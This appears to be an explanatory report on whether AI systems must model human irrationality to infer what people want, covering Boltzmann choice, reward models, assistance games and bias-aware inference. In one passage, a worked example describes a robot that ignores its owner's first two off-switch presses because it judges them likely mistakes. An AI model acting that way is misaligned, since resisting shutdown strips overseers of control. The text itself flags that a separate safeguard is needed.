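# Whether an AI must model human irrationality in order to serve people

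## The question and the ideas it rests on

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act in people's interests, disagree about whether such a system needs a model of human irrationality, that is, of how people choose badly by their own standards. For example, a small child at the top of a staircase might want to get past a fence, unaware that it prevents a fall, in a house run by an AI that could open it. An AI that goes by what the child is trying to do would open the fence. An AI with a model of children's mistakes might conclude that the child doesn't want a broken arm and is about to get one by accident. Or the AI might ignore how the child thinks and rely on its own knowledge of stairs.

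Hardly anyone would want the fence open, so we can't learn much from that case alone. When the person is an adult, the three approaches lead the AI to act differently. Someone who smokes, or who spends a tenth of each pay packet on lottery tickets, usually has a fair idea of the odds. An AI serving this person can treat the habit as a want, as a mistake, or as something it needn't judge.

### The terms

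A reward function, also called a utility function here, is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much a person wants it. A reward function for breakfast might give coffee a 3, tea a 2 and no drink at all a 0. The numbers need not correspond to amounts of feeling, and adding ten to each would not change the choice of drink. Describing wants this way assumes that they are settled. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay sceptical of several attempts to define what it means for an AI to help people, disputes this assumption, arguing that a person's goals are under-determined and that others can manipulate them. The definitions below set that worry aside and treat the reward function as fixed.

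Rational choice, in the technical sense, means picking the option with the highest expected reward, which is the sum of each possible outcome's reward multiplied by its probability. Suppose a commuter assigns a reward of −1 to carrying an umbrella and −5 to getting soaked. At a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected reward of −1.5, so the rational commuter carries it. At 10%, the expected reward of leaving it rises to −0.5, so the rational commuter leaves it at home. The definition doesn't restrict a person's goals, so someone who wants four thousand teaspoons and collects them efficiently is rational. It also doesn't require accurate beliefs, so a commuter who trusted a bad forecast may choose rationally and still get soaked. By this standard, the child at the fence may be reasoning perfectly well from a false belief about stairs.

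Bounded rationality means choosing with limited knowledge, time, attention and self-control, and so sometimes against one's own aims. A shopper with ten seconds to choose among forty kinds of yoghurt grabs the familiar one. A man sets his alarm for six to go running, then switches it off when it rings. Both fit the definition, but the shopper's shortcut is probably sensible, since a slightly better yoghurt isn't worth the time it would take to read forty labels, whereas the man may well regret his choice later. Psychologists disagree about cases like the shopper's. Some measure choices against the rules of logic and probability and count departures as errors. Others judge a rule of thumb by whether it suits the surroundings in which people use it. What counts as a mistake therefore depends partly on the standard chosen, even before AI is considered.

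In AI research, too, "rationality" can refer to artificial agents or to humans, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) note in their survey of rationality and irrationality in the field. They add that designers seldom want an agent to be as rational as possible, because a more human-like one may at times win more trust. Whether an AI should itself be a bit irrational is separate from the question of this report, which is whether it needs a model of irrational people.

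Systematic error is a mistake that goes in the same direction each time, unlike noise, which averages out. Suppose two travellers guess the length of a journey that always lasts 40 minutes. One guesses 30, 50, 45 and 35 minutes on four occasions, which average to the right answer. The other guesses 30 every time, so the average stays 10 minutes too low however many journeys they make.

The same difference shows up in choices. A woman who prefers tea picks up the coffee tin, half asleep, on ten mornings out of a hundred. An observer who goes by her most frequent choice gets her preference right. Suppose a man wants to stop snacking in the evening but finishes the crisps whenever an open bag is on the table. After a hundred such evenings, an observer who allows only for random slips will be very confident that he wants the crisps. The example assumes that he doesn't, which a real observer would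 have to find out. In Boltzmann rationality, the most common model of noisy choice, people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones. This fits the woman much better than the man.

Reward inference is working out a person's reward function from their behaviour or stated choices. People routinely do this with each other. If a colleague walks past two cafés to reach a third, they presumably like something about the third. The best-known machine version is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the system searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

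Inferring what people want has advantages over copying what they do. Someone who copies a driver's turns can reach only one address, but someone who knows that the driver wants to avoid tolls and arrive by nine can plan a route in another city, and perhaps a better one than the driver would have found. A reward function is also usually shorter to write down than a list of what someone does in every situation, and easier for a human to inspect. But inferring one requires an assumption about how people choose, and most of these methods assume that people choose optimally, or optimally apart from noise.

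A world model is an AI's learned model for predicting what follows from actions, including how people will act. Drivers have something similar. They expect a wet road to lengthen their braking distance and a child to follow a ball that rolls into the street. The second expectation is about a person, but it is part of the same model as the first. People can easily overlook this when they contrast knowing about the world with modelling people.

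The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a reward at the next step counts relative to the same reward now. A person who receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on values the sequence at r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. With γ at 0.99, the reward ten steps away still counts as about 9. The closer a person's γ is to 1, the more sense it makes for them to save for a pension. A low γ isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person may simply care less about the distant future. But someone who cares little about old age may have the same bank statements as someone who cares a great deal about it but can't stop spending.

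### Inferring what people want and predicting what they will do

An AI can make assumptions about a person's rationality both when it infers what they want from what they do and when it predicts what they will do with the options it provides. Much of the dispute comes from treating these two tasks as one.

A little notation helps. Call the procedure that turns a person's reward function into behaviour the planner, whether it is a good procedure or a bad one. Then

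behaviour = planner(reward function).

When the AI infers what a person wants, it observes their behaviour, on the left-hand side, and tries to find the reward function on the right, which requires an assumption about the planner. When it predicts, it tries to find the behaviour itself, in situations the person may not have met yet. It can do this using a reward function and a planner, or it can extrapolate from past behaviour without either, as a supermarket can forecast ice cream sales from the temperature without a theory of why people like ice cream.

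Predicting what a person will do is different from inferring what he wants. Suppose a man loses £50 at online poker most Fridays and tells his friends he wishes he would stop at £10. An AI assistant manages his account and could raise his limit to £1,000. If the assistant assumes he is rational, it infers that an evening of poker is worth £50 to him and discounts what he tells his friends. If he means what he says, that inference is wrong, and accurate forecasts of his losses wouldn't correct it. A statistical model trained on thousands of players might predict his losses next month to within a few pounds without containing any information about whether he wants to lose that much.

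The opposite failure is just as possible. The assistant correctly infers from what he says that he wants to stop at £10, but it assumes that he will therefore stop there, so it raises the limit. He loses the thousand by Saturday because the assistant has the right reward function but the wrong planner.

The claim that an AI must model human irrationality is really two claims. The first is that the AI must predict what people will do, including their blunders. This is fairly modest, since a good enough world model would do it without labelling anything a blunder. The second is that the AI must identify which actions are blunders, so that it can disregard them when inferring what people want. This is much more demanding, because someone has to supply a standard for what counts as a blunder. *Model of human (ir)rationality*, an early sketch from 2016, sets out two unknowns, the reward functions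 a person may be maximising and the policies (ways of acting) the person may be following. It adds that our own definition determines which human tendencies are biases and which are preferences. *Three anchorings: number, attitude, and taste* goes further, holding that nobody can deduce both an irrational agent's preferences and its rationality from observation without extra assumptions. If that is right, more data and better forecasting won't be enough to infer what people want.

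### The exchange of November 2022

The dispute got its present wording in a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers and amateurs argue. The thread began with a different topic, the optimizer's curse, which is the tendency for the option that looks best among many uncertain estimates to have been overestimated.

The essay above the thread illustrated the curse with a raffle. One prize is a book truly worth 10, and the winner's estimate of its value has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The other prizes are widgets worth 1 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 4. A single widget has only about a 1% chance of being valued above 10, but with a hundred widgets there is around a 70% chance that at least one will be. A winner who picks that widget over the book loses 9 units of value.

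Jacob Cannell, whose essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* appeared the same year, replied that the remedy was to keep options open, because estimates of far-off outcomes are poor and improve as the outcomes come nearer. Suppose one move leaves ten later choices open, and another leaves only the one of those ten that currently has the highest estimate. A procedure that looks only at the highest estimate scores the two moves equally. Cannell called this clearly wrong, since the high estimate may be a fluke and only the first move allows a change of mind. Applied to helping people, the idea was that an AI should increase their empowerment, roughly how much their actions can determine the future, and that this was "almost all we need".

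An early commenter replied that humans are not rational utility maximizers, so an AI might empower them to make a mistake. Another pointed out that people protect themselves from their own mistakes by removing options, such as with fences on stairs, restrictions on dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets that hide the live wires. Cannell answered that death and addiction are extremely disempowering, so a fence can increase empowerment over the long run. The commenter replied that an AI could recognize this only with a model of human irrationality, because a rational maximizer wouldn't make simple avoidable mistakes and would need no fence. The commenter added that modelling irrationality seemed "a difficult and ill-posed problem" that contained most of the difficulty of alignment. Cannell responded that no such model is necessary and that building one is "generally a mistake". He recast the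 example as a child who doesn't understand the fence, and said the AI should use its own more powerful world model.

The commenter was arguing that empowerment had promised a way around a very hard problem but had left it unsolved, rather than recommending that AIs model irrationality. The commenter and Cannell also seem to have been thinking partly of different tasks. "Ill-posed" fits inference, where several combinations of wants and mistakes may explain the same behaviour. But the commenter also asked how to specify that the AI should empower people with human-level rationality rather than ideal maximizers, which is largely a question of predicting what actual people would do with the power. Cannell's appeal to a better world model bears on prediction too, though a model can be excellent at predicting falls and poor at predicting children. These were short informal comments, and neither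 side worked out the distinction between inference and prediction.

People have taken three positions on this question. The first is that people are rational apart from random slips, so an AI can infer what they want from their behaviour. The second is that people make systematic mistakes, so an AI has to model those mistakes before it can tell what they want. The third, Cannell's, is that an AI should stop trying to infer what people want and widen their options instead, using its better knowledge of the world to judge what counts as wider.

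Cannell's position is attractive because it appears to avoid much of the work of modelling people. In a comment on *Questions about value lock-in, paternalism, and empowerment*, a supporter welcomed empowerment as a stand-in for the long-term part of what humanity wants, because an AI would then not need to model human utility functions precisely. The supporter added two large caveats, the first being that some explicit modelling still seems hard to avoid.

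## The case for treating people as rational

Hardly anyone who holds this view thinks people choose perfectly, so it allows for random mistakes. An earlier, stricter version assumed that people always pick the best option available. That version fails quickly, and the way it fails explains the model that replaced it.

### From perfect choice to noisy choice

Early methods of inverse reinforcement learning turned every observed choice into a constraint that the chosen option must have at least as high a reward as any available alternative. For example, the woman who prefers tea sometimes picks up the coffee tin half asleep. Her first tea morning gives r(tea) ≥ r(coffee), where r is her reward function, and her first coffee morning gives r(coffee) ≥ r(tea). Only a reward function that makes the two drinks equal satisfies both constraints, so the observer has to conclude that she doesn't care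 which she drinks, and another eighty-nine mornings of tea can't change that. A single coffee morning permanently rules out the hypothesis that she prefers tea and always acts on that preference, because that hypothesis gives coffee a probability of zero.

Indifference is also too easy an explanation. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. They wanted to learn taxi drivers' route preferences from noisy location records, and needed a model in which a poor route was unlikely rather than impossible.

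Their solution was a form of Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to an exponential of its reward:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / [sum of exp(β r(c′)) over every available option c′].

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose someone's rewards are 3 for coffee, 2 for tea and 0 for no drink. With β at 1, they choose coffee about 71% of the time, tea 26% and nothing 4%. With β at 3, they choose coffee about 95% of the time. With β at 0, they choose at random, and as β grows without limit, the model approaches perfect rationality.

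Why an exponential, rather than some other curve that favours better options? Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from a very thin description of a fallible person. Suppose we know only that someone's choices fall short of the best option by an average amount ε. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out pattern that fits, because any other would build in information we don't have. So we maximise the entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), while holding the average reward at the best reward minus ε and the total probability at 1. Setting the derivative for each option to zero gives

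−ln p(c) − 1 − μ + β r(c) = 0,

where μ and β are the multipliers attached to the two constraints. Rearranged, p(c) is a constant times exp(β r(c)), which is the Boltzmann formula. A larger average shortfall means a smaller β. In the breakfast example, β = 1 corresponds to a shortfall of about 0.36.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that Boltzmann rationality is equivalent to satisficing, or settling for a good enough option. That seems too strong. A man who takes the first drink worth at least 2 to him may drink tea every day because the tea is at the front of the cupboard. His average shortfall is 1, but the Boltzmann formula for that shortfall would spread his choices across different drinks. The derivation shows what to assume when we know only the average shortfall, not that people who settle for good enough choose this way.

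The same formula can also be derived by assuming that finding out which option is best takes effort, so a person stops looking before they are certain. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions this derivation, although it argues for going beyond the model. The model also has a long history outside AI. According to *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), researchers have used it to explain how people bet and where they look in advertisements.

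### Reading a preference off a percentage

With two options, A and B, the denominator cancels and the odds of choosing A are exp(β(r(A) − r(B))). Suppose a person picks A 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so

r(A) − r(B) = ln 4 / β ≈ 1.39/β.

The woman who makes tea on ninety mornings out of a hundred chooses it at odds of 9 to 1, so the estimated value of tea to her is about 2.20/β higher than that of coffee. Her ten cups of coffee now reduce the estimated gap, but she is still taken to prefer tea.

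Researchers can infer only the product of β and the reward gap from choices between two options. Someone who mildly prefers A and chooses carefully can pick A as often as someone who strongly prefers A and chooses carelessly. Researchers therefore usually fix β, often at 1, which sets the scale of the rewards.

### The same formula in language models

This two-option case is older than AI alignment. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model of paired comparisons in which each item has a positive strength, and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), the model becomes Boltzmann choice between two options with β = 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this substitution when deriving what it presents as the standard method for training a reward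 model. Economists know the formula as the binary logit model.

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers adjust the network until its scores make those picks as probable as possible, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If the network scores the preferred answer 1.39 higher than the other, it gives that pick a probability of 80%, and the penalty is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If the person had picked the other answer, the penalty would have been −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and training would have pushed the two scores closer together.

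The practice is current. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry objective as the most common one for reward models, and Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, report that developers typically hold β constant, which treats every departure from a person's true preferences as uniform noise. (Their own proposal is to lower β for comparisons that look biased.)

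The formula's wide use doesn't show that its users believe it, though. Engineers can use it because it trains good chatbots, without holding any view about human nature, and the 2025 textbook calls it only a useful approximation. The formula can also hide whether choices vary within each person or between people. If 80% of picks favour answer A, each person may pick A four times in five, or four people in five may always pick A while the fifth always picks B, in which case nobody has made a mistake. The formula gives 1.39/β either way. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against reading a score pooled from many evaluators as a neutral human preference.

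### Assistance games

The AI described so far only watches people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that watching is a poor way to learn what someone wants, since a person who makes coffee efficiently never shows an observer where the spare beans are. The paper proposes a game between a person and a robot, now called an assistance game. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions, updates its beliefs as it sees what the person does, and acts on them. It has a reason to learn because it can't serve the person well otherwise, and the person has a reason to teach it.

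In one example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and the robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Without the robot, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would infer a clear preference for staples from that choice and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each would look like a tiny mistake to an observer who ignored the robot, but it is sensible because the person gives up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later.

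The game's definition doesn't require Boltzmann rationality, but the robot needs some model of how the person's actions depend on θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that simply collected the most reward. When the researchers varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be, an intermediate setting worked best. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that assumes perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best path. Allowing for noise may therefore help even with a careful teacher. However, the teachers were algorithms, so the experiment didn't test how well the model fits people.

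Assistance games have grown considerably since then. Earlier studies allowed at most about ten possible reward parameters, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) worked with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ in a building game similar to Minecraft. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes full planning in such games as still too slow while the robot is running, and gives exact solutions only for a class of problems in which one step settles what the person wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a repeated version of the game, guaranteed to earn about 63% of what the best joint strategy would. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

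### Why settle for so simple a model

Those limits help to explain the first argument for treating people as rational, which is that the problem is already hard and this assumption keeps it solvable by computers. To model the taxi drivers' choices, Ziebart and colleagues represented Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 road segments. When actions have predictable results, as turning at a junction does, their fitting problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the remaining 7,403. Given the start and destination, it predicted routes that shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest way.

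That is a success at prediction, but nobody checked whether the inferred penalties for left turns and side streets matched what the drivers cared about. The method does offer a limited guarantee about wants. If a person's reward is a weighted sum of the features in the model, a machine that matches the person's average features gets as much reward as the person does, whatever the true weights are. The machine also falls as far short of the best possible reward as the person does, which is fine if the person is a taxi driver but less so if they keep losing at poker.

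In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) consider the usual models of behaviour far from accurate and would rather learn the link between behaviour and reward from examples with known rewards. Even so, they accept that the usual models give solvable problems.

The model also needs very little information about people, just one number, β, for each person demonstrating. A model of forgetfulness, temptation and overconfidence needs a number for each, and may be flexible enough to explain almost any behaviour as a distorted pursuit of almost any goal. The same β can serve for many kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues apply the formula to spoken instructions, physical corrections and even the tidy row of shoes by a door, by asking in each case what else the person could have done. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022)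 reports that a noisy model with a learned β can also approximate many known systematic biases.

Because random slips average out, more data also makes the estimate more precise, and the AI doesn't have to work out which choices were slips. For the person who chooses A 80% of the time, with β set to 1, sampling error would typically put the estimated gap between 1.15 and 1.66 after 100 choices, and between 1.36 and 1.41 after 10,000.

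The argument from deference probably has the widest appeal outside engineering. If an AI may classify a person's steady habits as errors, it may also overrule them. The Boltzmann model gives it no way to classify them as errors. Someone who knows the odds and keeps buying lottery tickets wants lottery tickets, and the AI should not tell them otherwise. Jeon and colleagues similarly treat switching a robot off as a choice between stopping it and letting it continue, from which the robot should learn that stopping was better.

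The deference is only partial, because the model allows for isolated mistakes. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that carrying on is better for its owner, and that the owner presses the off switch 80% of the time when stopping is better and 20% of the time when it isn't. A press is four times as likely when stopping is better, so one press lowers the robot's confidence only to 83%. If the robot treats further presses as independent evidence, a second lowers its confidence to 54% and a third to 23%. A robot that acted on these beliefs would ignore the first two presses and stop at the third. Because the robot may defer only when its owner chooses consistently, an off switch that has to work the first time needs some other safeguard.

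Holders of the view also argue that a richer model may be wrong in worse ways. Suppose a woman spends a large part of her salary on concerts. An assistant that assumes she is rational buys the tickets, while one with a model of impulsive spending might decide that she would prefer to save and block the purchase. If the first assistant is wrong, she gets more of something she already chooses, whereas a mistake by the second deprives her of something she wanted because of a theory about her. This argument seems right for small purchases. It is weaker when the AI can do much more than the person could alone, as when an assistant raises a gambler's limit from £50 to £1,000. It also doesn't show which error is more common or more harmful, and in the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), even a rough model of a systematic error often did better than the Boltzmann assumption.

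### What the view has to assume

All these arguments depend on people's errors not systematically favouring some options over others. More exactly, the formula requires that if A is worth more to a person than B, the person chooses A more often. How tempting an option is, how easy it is to reach and how recently the person saw an advert for it may affect the choice only through the reward.

Adjusting β can't relax that requirement. The inferred gap between two options is the logarithm of the odds divided by β, so as long as β is positive, the AI infers that the person prefers the option they pick more often. Suppose a man wants to stop snacking but finishes the crisps on 95 evenings out of 100. With β at 1, the AI infers that he prefers eating them by about 2.9. With β at 0.1, which makes him a very erratic chooser, it infers a preference of about 29. If the AI instead holds the size of the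 gap fixed and lowers β, each evening becomes weaker evidence, so other evidence, such as his saying that he wants to stop, can have more influence. But the evenings are still evidence that he prefers eating the crisps.

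## The case for modelling people's mistakes

The man who finishes the crisps does the same thing nearly every evening, but other people's own choices conflict in a regular way that random slips can't explain. Suppose a dessert gives a woman 3 units of pleasure when she eats it and 4 units of discomfort later, when it keeps her awake, and she gives future consequences half weight. If a waiter asks her in the evening, only the discomfort is in the future, so the dessert looks worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = +1. If she orders in the morning for the evening, both the pleasure and the discomfort are in the future, so it looks worth 0.5 × (3 − 4) = −0.5. If going without dessert is worth 0 and β is 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts that she will choose the dessert 73% of the time in the evening and 38% in the morning.

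An AI that treats her mistakes only as random noise would infer a value of +1 from the evenings and −0.5 from the mornings, but the same dessert can't have both values. Changing β doesn't help, because any positive β leaves one value above zero and the other below it. If the AI pools all her choices, its estimate depends on when it watched her, even though neither she nor the dessert has changed. Equal numbers of mornings and evenings give a value of about +0.22, while nine evenings for every morning give about +0.83.

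Ordinary impatience can't explain the reversal either. With a constant discount factor γ, moving the dessert further into the future shrinks its pleasure and its cost by the same proportion, so a dessert that looks good in the evening still looks good in the morning. The reversal requires extra weight on the present, which economists call present bias.

An AI with a model of present bias can fit both sets of choices. If p is the pleasure, c the later cost and w the weight on anything later, then

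p − wc = 1 and w(p − c) = −0.5.

If w is 0.5, then p = 3 and c = 4, so the dessert is worth −1 overall. But the two equations have three unknowns, so other solutions also fit. A weight of 0.25 gives a pleasure of 2, a cost of 4 and an overall value of −2. The overall value is negative for any weight between 0 and 1, but to find its size the AI needs another kind of choice, such as one involving a treat with no later cost. If that treat looks worth 2 in the evening and 1 when she orders it in the morning, the weight is 0.5.

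Even then, calling −1 the true value also assumes that her good is the sum of pleasure and cost at full weight. Someone could reply that the evening's valuation should count because she eats the dessert in the evening, or that what she wants really does change with the hour. Her choices would look the same in each case, so we cannot tell from her behaviour alone which view is right. Choosing between them requires a normative assumption, which is a premise about what counts as a person's good or as a mistake.

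The example also weakens the argument from deference. The woman's morning order is a choice too, and an assistant that replaces it with whatever she asks for at night overrules her. The assistant can't work out which of her two choices to respect just by assuming that she is rational.

### Inferring wants, beliefs and temptation together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that infers what people want while allowing for false beliefs and present bias. It models present bias with hyperbolic discounting, which divides an outcome's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets the strength of the discounting. If k is 1 and the delay is measured in days, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so a person takes $100 today instead. When the payments are 30 and 31 days away, they count as about $3.23 and $3.44, so the person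 prefers to wait for the larger one.

The program tracks simulated people as they walk around a small grid of restaurants. One of them, Alice, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but ends up eating at a doughnut shop on the way. Her route makes little sense if she wanted doughnuts all along, since another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, and stopping there makes little sense if she wanted to eat at the café.

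Temptation could explain it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice and the café 10, again with k at 1. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is four steps away and counts as 6/5 = 1.2, while the café is seven steps away and counts as 10/8 = 1.25, so she sets out for the café. Later, the second doughnut shop is one step away and counts as 3, while the café is three steps away and counts as 2.5, so she goes into the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't foresee that she'll change her mind. Another simulated person, Beth, has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around the shop.

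To work backwards from a route, the program considers many possible people. Each has a reward function, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a discounting type (none, naive or sophisticated like Beth), a value of k and a value of β. For each, it calculates

P(person | route) ∝ P(route | person) × P(person).

The last term is the probability before seeing the route, and Evans and colleagues spread it evenly over the ranges they allowed. The program can therefore keep several explanations open. Alice may be naive, or just very erratic. If a noodle shop on Beth's longer route turns out to be closed, she may have gone that way to avoid doughnuts, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

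In one test, a simulated person chose doughnuts on two trips out of three and took the long way round to the café on the other. The program, which allowed for present bias, gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A version without present bias found it more likely that the person preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the café trip as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% said the person preferred the café.

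That is close to an even split, and the reported margin of seven percentage points includes 50%. But if people assumed that others most want whatever they choose most often, nearly all of the 50 should have said doughnuts. Background information also affected people's judgments. In another experiment, 120 people knew that Alice was familiar with the restaurants and had seen earlier trips of hers that suggested she liked the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation of her detour. Without that information, a separate group thought it more plausible that Alice hadn't known about the nearer branch or simply preferred the second one, and the program also ranked those explanations above temptation. In the made-up example, temptation explains the detour only if the café is worth between 9.6 and 12 to her, whereas the other explanations fit a wider range of values.

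These results show that the program reasons somewhat as people do about each other. They can't show that the program or people are right, because Alice is fictional and has no preference to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

An AI can sometimes ask people about their false beliefs instead of inferring them. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to a museum. She doesn't know about the metro, so it doesn't occur to her to mention that she wants to walk past the landmarks. In the paper's method, the AI works out what she may have taken for granted and asks her about it.

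### Learning the mistakes from examples

The restaurant program can find only the mistakes its designers thought of. A graduate student might allow a month for a paper she expects to take two weeks and still miss the deadline. If the AI's only model of error is present bias, it might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) to argue that any list of biases will be wrong somewhere. They tried to learn the planning process itself, so that nobody would need to list its faults.

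Shah and colleagues had to make some assumptions, because any behaviour can fit any reward function if there are no limits on how a person might plan. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. That still doesn't distinguish a perfect planner from one who wants the opposite and always picks the worst action for getting it, so they added a second assumption to each of their two methods. In the first, they assumed that the AI already knows what the person wants in some tasks, and in the second, that the person plans almost optimally.

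Both methods use a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns the probability of each move. In the first, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 maps with known rewards to match the person's moves. They then froze the network and, for 1,000 new maps, adjusted the guessed rewards until the moves matched again. In the second, they trained the network to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the guessed rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

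The "people" were twelve simulated planners on 14-by-14 grids. Six had no random noise. One of these was perfect, and the other five were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The remaining six were noisy versions of the same planners. For each planner, Shah and colleagues measured the reward an AI would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. This table averages those percentages within each group of six.

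| How the AI models the person | Planners without noise | Planners with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect planners | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann planners | 75% | 85% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned planner, person assumed nearly optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, person assumed nearly optimal | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner worked better overall than training the network on either standard assumption. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network at all. For the perfect planner, an exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward, compared with 87% for the first learning method. Their conclusion seems too strong for the noisy planners, where the exact calculation recovered only about half as much as the first method. An exact model works very well when it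 is nearly right about the person, and "nearly right" can include some real mistakes, since five of the six noise-free planners were biased. Shah and colleagues recommended combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about particular biases.

Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner in their method, Supervised Reward Inference. They train a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it can infer a reward function directly from new behaviour. They don't need to know how people behave or why, but they assume that people behave the same way during training and later use. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred rewards approach the best guess that the behaviour allows. On the grids that Shah and colleagues used, the method did almost perfectly with all twelve planners, which suggests that the earlier losses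 came largely from having to learn a planner and then invert it.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the demonstrations showed the arm only reaching towards the place where an object should go, without picking it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards moved the object about 82% of the way to its goal, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress. When the demonstrations consistently showed the arm reaching towards the wrong place, the network could still learn to correct the error, and it handled such errors better than severe noise. A systematic mistake may therefore do less damage than a random one, if the AI has examples from which to learn the pattern.

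Those examples require a lot of labelling. The robot experiments normally used 12.8 million labels, from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the robot closed only about 2% of the distance in a version of the picking task with poor demonstrations. When the labels didn't cover the situations that a robot later explored, the inferred rewards sometimes had loopholes that the robot could exploit.

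In a simulator, the researchers write the rewards themselves and can label as many situations as they like. For the woman and her dessert, someone would have to decide what she really wants before training begins. If the labels follow her morning orders, the network will learn to treat her evening choices as mistakes, and vice versa. The method needs no theory of her errors, but the labels still contain a normative assumption.

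### People who learn and people who look only a few steps ahead

Some mistakes go away with practice. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before finding that they like thrillers best, so their early choices are a poor guide to their tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer could infer from such a person's choices under two different assumptions about how the person learns.

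Regret is the reward a person loses by not always picking the best option. If their average regret shrinks towards zero, an observer can do nearly as well as they do by guessing that their latest choice is the best one. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values each option. For example, someone who values thrillers at 10 and settles on them has no further regret whether they value comedies at 9 or 1, so the observer may never learn which it is.

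The second assumption is that the person chooses according to the Boltzmann formula and that their estimates of each option's value approach the truth. An observer who knows β can then recover the differences in value by counting how often the person picks each option. For example, the observer can work out how much the person likes comedies from the occasional times they pick one. The results are all theoretical, and both assumptions leave out mistakes that people keep making. The man with the crisps gives in on 95 evenings out of 100, and if giving in is a mistake, his average regret never shrinks.

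Systematic mistakes can also reveal preferences that rational behaviour would not. *Human irrationality* gives the example of someone near two rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer can't tell which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more. An observer who knows that the person is an optimist can infer their preference from the direction they take.

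Most of these studies used simulated people or no people at all. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real people playing two simulated road games. 52 people crossed a street in one game, and 47 overtook cars on a motorway in the other. The researchers assumed that the reward function behind each decision stays the same however far ahead the person looks, but that how far they look depends on the situation. For the street game, they trained four planners that counted rewards explicitly over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and used a rough learned estimate for everything beyond. Another network then learned how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

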